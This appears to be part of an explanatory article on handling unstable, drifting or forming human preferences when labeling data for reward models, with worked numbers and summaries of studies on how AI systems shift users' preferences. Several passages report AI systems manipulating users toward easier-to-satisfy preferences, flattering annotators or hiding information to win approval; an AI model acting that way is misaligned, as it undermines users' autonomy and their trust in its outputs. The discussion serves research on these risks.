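The Bayesian method did better than random questions even when the noise was a large random error added to the gap between two options. But when the person's weights varied from one comparison to the next, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level. A mood that makes someone care less about detail for an evening is closer to this second kind of noise.

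These are simulations, and real preferences may change less abruptly. Still, a developer can protect against such failures with little extra effort by choosing some of the questions in every region at random. Random questions also provide a fair test of the model's accuracy, because a method that selects difficult comparisons produces an unrepresentative set.

### How much each label should count

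Once the labels are in, the developer can multiply each label's contribution to the training loss by a weight:

loss = Σ weight × loss on that label

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest basing the weight on how consistent the annotator is, how consistently people answer the item, and how little the answers depend on its wording. Other methods change the loss or the labels themselves. Each suits a different cause of instability:

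| Method | Suits | Effect if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights | One preference measured with varying precision | People with noisy answers lose influence |
| Noise-robust loss | Random slips at a known rate | Weak preferences look strong, and new ones look like errors |
| Recency weights | Lasting change, or a preference that is forming | Good old labels go to waste |
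| Soft labels | A settled but weak preference | Old and new preferences blend into a compromise |
| Exclusion | Non-attitudes and careless answers | Real but weak preferences disappear |

Inverse-variance weighting weights each measurement by 1 divided by its noise variance. If two scores of the same preference have noise variances of 1 and 4, the first gets 80% of the weight. The method is wrong for raw choices, because their variance depends on the preference itself. A choice from a region where the person picks one option with probability 0.95 would count about five times as much as one from a region where the probability is 0.5, just because the preference is stronger in the first region. The Bradley–Terry loss already allows for the extra variation near a toss-up.

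Weights also can't repair a label. If the woman truly prefers A 95% of the time but random slips reverse 20% of her answers, she picks A 77% of the time. Giving all these answers half the weight leaves the share at 77%. A noise-robust method corrects it instead. If ε is the share of answers that slips reverse, the basic correction is:

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This gives (0.77 − 0.20)/0.60, or 95%. But if she made no slips and 77% was her real preference, the correction raises her Bradley–Terry gap from 1.2 to 2.9. Drift causes a different error. Suppose she picked A 85 times, then changed her mind and picked B 15 times. The corrected share of A is 108%, so the model would treat A as certain and her new preference as a run of slips.

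Recency weighting has the opposite problem when answers vary because of noise. If she has picked A in 80% of 400 answers and her preference never changed, the standard error of that share is 2 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is at least 6 points. A developer could easily mistake the resulting fluctuations in the estimate for further drift. Using a separate discount rate for each region limits the damage to regions where the developer has misdiagnosed the cause.

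A soft label records that a person chose A in, say, 70% of repeats, rather than just A. Sheng and colleagues tested a similar method, which keeps and weights every distinct label an item received. When labels were 60% accurate, this method did at least as well as majority voting on every dataset and usually better. At 80% accuracy, it had no advantage. Soft labels fail when the answers come from different periods, because they average an old preference with a new one.

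Excluding volatile preferences distorts the data that remain, even though it seems the safest option. Suppose a developer asks every comparison twice and keeps only those where the two answers match. If a woman picks A 80% of the time, both answers are A in 64% of cases and both are B in 4%, so A makes up 94% of what the developer keeps. Her Bradley–Terry gap, the log-odds that she picks A over B, rises from 1.39 to 2.77. This filter doubles every such gap, whatever its size. If the developer filters the test data in the same way, the reward model also looks better, because the answers that are hardest to predict are gone.

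Ghafouri and colleagues describe exclusion as a conservative approach that may discard valid answers, and consider it most appropriate when the problems come from identifiable annotators or items. They suggest setting the cut-off by repeating some questions with obvious answers. A rating then counts as inconsistent if it changes by more than the average difference on those questions plus 1.5 to 2 standard deviations. This separates ordinary imprecision from larger inconsistencies, but doesn't show whether the larger ones come from carelessness or a change of mind.

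### When weights change whose views count

Weighting people by consistency is harmless if everyone has the same preference and some report it less reliably, but it is risky if the less consistent people want something different. Suppose half of a group prefers long answers and picks them 95% of the time. The other half prefers short answers but picks them only 70% of the time, perhaps because they are reading in a second language. Long answers then get 62.5% of the choices, although the group is evenly split. If the developer weights people by how far their repeat agreement exceeds chance, the weights are 0.81 and 0.16, and the share for long answers rises to 84%.

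Something similar may happen in real data, since leaving out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms changed some majority verdicts on harm. Checking the demographics of the people who lose influence might not reveal the problem, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics, religion and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. A filter could therefore remove equal shares of every demographic group and still remove the people on one side of a disagreement.

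A developer can avoid this by first estimating each person's preference, with a noise correction suited to that person, and then counting everyone equally. The weights then determine which of a person's labels to trust, without reducing that person's influence. Less consistent people need more labels to reach the same precision, about four times as many in the example. Collecting these labels costs more than giving those people less weight, but a developer who can't afford it should at least compare the model's outputs with and without the weights.

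### One budget for four regions

Suppose the woman agrees to answer 100 comparisons over ten weeks, and earlier tests suggest that she has a different kind of preference in each of four regions. She has long known how much detail she wants in medical explanations. She leans towards plain paragraphs over bullet points, but only picks them about 70% of the time. Her taste in training plans has been changing since her injury, and she is still working out how warmly a chatbot should talk to her. The methods above suggest a plan like this, although the exact numbers are only illustrative:

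| Region | State | Labels | What to ask | Treatment in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical detail | Settled | 10 | One old comparison a week | Equal weight for old and new labels |
| Layout | Noisy | 30 | Ten comparisons, three times each on different days | Soft labels |
| Training plans | Drifting | 30 | Three comparisons a week, old and new | Recency weights |
| Warmth | Forming | 30 | Nothing for four weeks, then five comparisons a week | Little weight for early labels |

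The questions on medical detail are audits. If she gives the expected answer 95% of the time, two surprises in a row would occur by chance once in 400 pairs of audits, so they would justify several more questions on another day. In the layout region, if her 70% preference applies to all ten comparisons, the majority of 30 answers will match it about 98% of the time. Collecting the three answers to each comparison on different days keeps one tired evening from affecting all three.

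For training plans, the timing of the comparisons matters more than their number. Thirty comparisons in the first week would measure her taste precisely, but the results would then go out of date. The developer should also ask some of the later questions sooner if she mentions that her ligament has healed.

For warmth, she needs to experience different tones before she answers more questions. During the first four weeks, the assistant could vary its tone and occasionally ask her what she liked or disliked about a reply. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014) offers some support for helping people at this stage. It describes how people's idea of a category changes while they label examples, which makes their labels inconsistent, and proposes a technique to help them refine the idea consistently. In their study of kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues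 suggest pointing out contradictory answers to people who seem to weigh many features in every case. The developer should do this only after finishing any blind repeats, because once she has seen her contradictions, she will try to avoid them.

Neyman allocation would produce almost the same totals. If her choices about training plans and warmth each split evenly over the ten weeks, it gives 13 labels to medical detail, 27 to layout, and 30 each to training plans and warmth. The standard deviation can be the same whether a preference has reversed, is still forming, or is random. In this example, knowing the cause of the instability hardly changes how many questions the developer asks, but it changes when to ask them and what to do with the answers.

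The diagnoses will sometimes be wrong, so regions must be able to change category. A region that fails its audits should move to the drifting schedule. A region where her answers have stopped shifting can move to audits, which frees most of its questions for other regions. A few random questions in each region would help catch mistakes that the scheduled questions miss.

This plan is an inference from methods that researchers developed separately, mostly for labels with right answers or for simulated people. None of the studies described here trained a reward model on labels that a developer had collected and weighted in this way. Son and colleagues tested recency weights, but only on simulated drift. Ghafouri and colleagues, who propose the consistency weights, regard it as an open question how the weights affect reward models and how much checking a developer must do before the data noticeably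 improve.

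## Which preference should count when it changes

Recency weights favour what a person wants now, while equal weights favour what she has wanted most often. Choosing between them means deciding whose judgement an assistant should follow. Suppose the woman from the running example tells her assistant, once her ligament has healed, to give her demanding plans and ignore her excuses. A month later she asks for an easy week. A developer could measure both preferences and their stability perfectly and still not know which request the assistant should honour. Keswani and colleagues raise the same question about changing views on kidney allocation, and think the answer depends on whether a change is arbitrary or reflects new values.

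### A model of preferences that a system can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal structure. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It consists of states of the world, actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the world:

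chance of (next world state, next θ), given (world state, θ, action)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, which scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state. Someone can therefore object today to a future in which she would be happily manipulated. If no plan is best according to every θ she could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to choose which state's scores count.

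Their main example is Bob, who uses a recommendation system. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. The two versions of Bob score these actions differently:

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
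| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose there are three steps and Bob starts in his natural state. If Bob scores each step as it happens, doing nothing totals 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. A system that maximises his satisfaction from moment to moment will therefore convert him, although natural Bob would score the whole plan at −300. If natural Bob's objection were ten times as strong, conversion would still eventually score higher than doing nothing, but it would take 13 steps instead of three.

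Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column shows what each implies for a Bob who starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | Converts him, given three steps |
| Final reward | Bob at the end, judging every step | Converts him, even with one step |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Leaves him alone |
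| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences evolve | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob, each of whom must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

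Five of the eight objectives protect Bob here, but Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are simple and the scores are invented, so they prove that an objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

### The earlier preference and the latest one

The best argument for following the earlier preference is that people sometimes ask for help resisting what they will want later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If the assistant obeys when she later asks for fast food, her first instruction was pointless.

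But an earlier preference can also trap someone. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, a system with the initial-reward objective will keep him one, and convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The objective also doesn't prevent the system from changing people. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, and will keep encouraging him even after it finds that he hates the life.

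The latest preference has the advantage of belonging to the person who has to live with the answer. It also reflects whatever she has learned, and a developer can measure it by asking her. But the system may have helped to produce it. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training on human choices to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. Such training can therefore reward a chatbot for flattering them or hiding information.

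Looking only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem, because clickbait raises engagement immediately and users become disillusioned only later. A longer horizon makes clickbait less attractive but gives slower forms of influence, such as building a habit, time to work.

Son and colleagues place their recency weighting between two of these objectives. It favors people's current preferences during training, but the chatbot then stays fixed, so people use one that reflects their past preferences.

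### The preference a person would reach

If a preference is still forming, both the earlier and the latest answers may be poor guides to what the person would want after more experience. An assistant could aim for that later preference instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this works well if people change only because they are learning what they like. The target is then fixed, as in the assistive bandit, even though the person doesn't know it yet. The problem is harder when experience changes the person's values, because the target then changes too.

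The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences teach people what they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they want. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about most. She therefore can't choose by imagining the outcome and asking how much she would like it, and other parents can't tell her how she would feel. Paul suggests that she can instead decide whether she wants to discover who she would become. Few choices about chatbots matter this much, but an assistant could borrow the idea by asking whether a person wants to try a new style for a while, instead of predicting that she will like it.

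There may also be no single preference to predict. If the woman would come to like warm replies after a month of warm ones and plain replies after a month of plain ones, what she would want after experience depends on which style she gets. The earlier test for anchoring, which randomly varies what people see first, can detect this. If the groups' preferences remain different, the developer partly determines what people will want by choosing the first style.

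### Compromise and restraint

A compromise gives every version of the person some influence. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that someone whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the woman's selves score two kinds of training plan as follows:

| Self | Demanding plan | Gentle plan |
|---|---|---|
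| Past | 8 | 3 |
| Present | 2 | 7 |
| Future | 7 | 4 |

The gentle plan wins by 5.3 to 4.7 with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, but the demanding plan wins by 5.8 to 4.6 with weights of 30%, 30% and 40%. Weighting the scores is better than averaging her labels, because it picks the plan with the most support instead of a half-demanding plan that perhaps none of her selves wants. But the weights decide the result, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting them. The calculation also assumes that an 8 from her past self means as much as an 8 from her future self, which we can't establish from her choices.

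Economists have tried to avoid such comparisons. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that A is better than B for a person only if she never chooses B when A is available, under any conditions the analyst accepts as relevant. If the woman usually picks long answers but picked a short one on a Thursday when she was tired, neither is better by this standard. The analyst may exclude Thursday's choice by arguing that she misunderstood the options, but that requires evidence beyond the choice itself.

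The ParetoUD objective similarly requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of a person. Among the plans that qualify, the system picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. This protects people from clear harm, but in Bob's case the only plan that qualifies is to do nothing.

Doing nothing also has no clear meaning for a chatbot, which has to reply in some tone. If a person has no settled view on how warm the replies should be, the nearest equivalent is probably to vary the tone without tailoring it to her and ask again later. She may get some replies she dislikes in the meantime, and even a varied default gives her some experiences and not others.

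In 2020, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck instead learned from people whose choices don't depend on how an analyst presents the options. Suppose 70% of people choose the long answer when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If coming first never makes an answer less attractive, 40% choose the long answer in either position, 30% choose the short answer in either position, and the other 30% follow the order. Among the consistent choosers, 40 out of 70, or 57%, prefer the long answer.

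To apply this 57% to everybody, the developer must assume that the inconsistent people have similar preferences to the consistent ones, or adjust for the differences. Without such an assumption, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The method suits arbitrary differences such as the order of answers. Treating dates the same way would be a mistake, because it would exclude anyone who had changed their mind, including those who had learned the most.

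### Tests for a legitimate change

All of these proposals work better if the developer can first exclude changes that shouldn't count. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several signs of a legitimate change, and each requires different data:

| Test | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information: does the preference rest on accurate beliefs? | Beliefs before and after, what the person saw, and her choices after a correction | True facts can still be one-sided |
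| Reflection: does it survive time and thought? | Reasons, and repeated answers on other days, away from the system | Thinking about a choice can itself change the preference |
| Endorsement: does she approve of the change? | Her views on changing, both before and after | A manipulated person may approve |
| No manipulation: did the system use means she would object to? | Its outputs, what it left out, what its training rewarded, and a comparison group | Honest influence can still be harmful |

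Records of choices contain little information about why a preference changed. If a user picks long answers one month and short ones the next, she may have learned how to use short answers, or the assistant may have started padding the long ones. Her choices could be identical in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues show a further difficulty by applying the numbers in Bob's table to a second story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired and object to them. If her scores match Bob's, the two problems are mathematically identical. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommendation system to leave Bob alone. No rule can give both answers if it uses only the scores and how actions change people.

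A richer model might separate the cases by including what makes them different. Carroll and colleagues accept that the current model is incomplete, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. A partial remedy is to ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. Diana may be glad to have a trainer that overrules her on tired evenings, but she has to say so when the trainer isn't already influencing her answer.

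### Separating influence from drift

Before judging a system's influence, the developer has to measure it. If everybody uses the same assistant, the data contain only the total:

observed change = change that would have happened anyway + change caused by the system

A system that slowly makes people fonder of warm replies will look like one that is following their natural drift. The usual solution is a holdout group, which a developer selects at random and doesn't expose to the system or feature. If liking for warmth rises by 10 points among users and by 4 in the holdout group, the system caused a rise of about 6 points on average. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error with 100 people in each group is 2.8 points, so even this effect is only just detectable. The comparison also can't show how much of any one person's change the system caused.

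In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised people's exposure to a chatbot. They built five versions of Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very friendly, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, which helps separate the effects of repeated use from those of time passing.

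In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions fell while ratings of the cold ones rose. Helpfulness ratings differed little between versions throughout the month. A developer who collected labels only in the first session would therefore overestimate how engaging people find friendliness after a month, but would estimate how helpful they find it more accurately.

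Enjoyment and attachment also moved in different directions. People's sadness at ending their conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, and more steeply with the friendly versions, while their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Whether a chatbot appears to be becoming more or less valuable to people can therefore depend on which measure of what they want is used. Kirk and colleagues also found that four weeks of use changed people's beliefs about AI consciousness and had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

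In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen an AI. Yet five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI in future, whichever they had originally wanted. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

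This shift may have happened because people learned that an AI was more supportive than they expected. Shi and colleagues collected some of the data needed to check this by asking people about emotional support, judgement, confidentiality and advice before and after the short conversations. If changes in these beliefs explained the shift, and the new beliefs were accurate, the information test would favour the new preference. A shift that remained after allowing for beliefs would look more like habit or attachment.

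Other recent experiments suggest influence but are harder to interpret. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful as the sessions went on, whichever version they used. These changes could therefore come from using any chatbot, or just from growing familiarity with the task. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, observed that people felt less understood over time, so repeated use doesn't always deepen the relationship.

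*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that effect from a study with 12 sessions over three weeks. For one measure, the researchers left the first survey's answers out of the analysis because that survey asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot. A developer who wants to measure how each person changes should ask the same question each time.

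### Predicting influence before deployment

A holdout group reveals influence only after some people have experienced it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict it beforehand. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict each user's next preferences.
2. Have a new recommendation system interact with simulated users based on that model.
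3. Compare the preferences that result with two "safe" references, the users' initial preferences and those they would have developed under random recommendations.
4. Retrain the system with an extra reward for choices that also score well by the two references.

In the main test, the true preferences were themselves simulated, so the researchers could check the results exactly. "Short-sighted" describes a system that maximises immediate engagement, and the other two systems plan ahead:

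| Preferences used to score the choices | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term system got the most engagement by moving people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. What people ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The extra reward reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Some of that success was to be expected, since the researchers trained the system on the same measures they used to judge it.

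When the method had to estimate people's preferences from past choices, it still ranked the two long-term systems correctly, but it made the manipulative one look too safe. It scored that system at +2.05 by the random-recommendation standard, when the true score was −1.09. Such a model is therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for certifying one as harmless. The method also assumed a known rule for how preferences produce choices, although it still worked when that rule was moderately wrong. Random recommendations are only a rough substitute for having no recommendation system, because they influence people too.

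### Why unformed preferences are easiest to steer

A system rewarded for people's later approval has most to gain by steering those whose preferences are still forming. Suppose an assistant writes warm replies better than plain ones, so people who like warmth approve of 90% of its warm replies, while people who like plainness approve of only 70% of its plain ones. Changing someone's settled preference for plainness to one for warmth might take 50 warm replies, of which she approves only 20%. This loses 25 approvals compared with plain replies, and the assistant needs another 125 warm replies at the 90% rate to recover them. Someone without a preference may like both styles equally at first, so steering her towards warmth loses no approvals. She may sincerely approve of the warm replies afterwards, even if she would have preferred plain ones after trying both.

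Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case with two cognitive states, predictable effects and no way to reverse a change. If the person's average satisfaction after a change can exceed the best possible average without it, a system that maximises moment-to-moment satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will cause the change, even without an explicit goal of manipulating anyone.

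Early labels can have the same effect by accident. If the woman currently picks plain replies 60% of the time, there is still a 32% chance that most of her first five labels will favour warmth. If the assistant then shows her only warm replies, she may come to like them through mere exposure, and new labels will seem to confirm the first five. Retraining on the new labels doesn't help, because by then they accurately describe what she prefers. The developer can vary the replies before collecting many labels, as in the earlier plan for warmth, and can also show one group of users replies that don't depend on their early choices.

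### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should accept that AI systems shape preferences and control how they do it. In their proposal, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five conditions:

- Its actions shouldn't create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
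- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where a baseline system would have taken them.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't grow.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

This proposal is more permissive than ParetoUD, which Kanwal and Tran criticise for favouring inaction. For example, their proposal would allow a tutor to change what a student finds interesting. The main objection is that somebody still has to make the hard choices when setting the baseline, the distance measure and the limits. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and also that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. They present the proposal as a starting point and have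 not tested it on people.

The second condition has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. It asks the person as she is at the end, and converted Bob would happily endorse his conversion. The other conditions therefore have to prevent manipulation, and the most direct of them measures influence as:

total influence = sum over time of the distance between her average preference with the system and with the baseline

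This formula counts a lasting change again at every step. With a limit of 5, a permanent shift of only 0.1 uses up the allowance after 50 steps, even if it came from one useful lesson. A shift ten times as large that disappears after four steps uses only 4 of the 5. Kanwal and Tran intend a second limit to restrict speed, but it caps the distance at each step, so it treats a sudden shift and a gradual one of the same size alike.

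Averaging can also hide influence altogether. If a system is equally likely to push someone towards warmth or away from it, her average preference stays at the baseline and the formula gives zero. Comparing the whole range of likely preferences with and without the system would detect this, but would need far more data than comparing averages.
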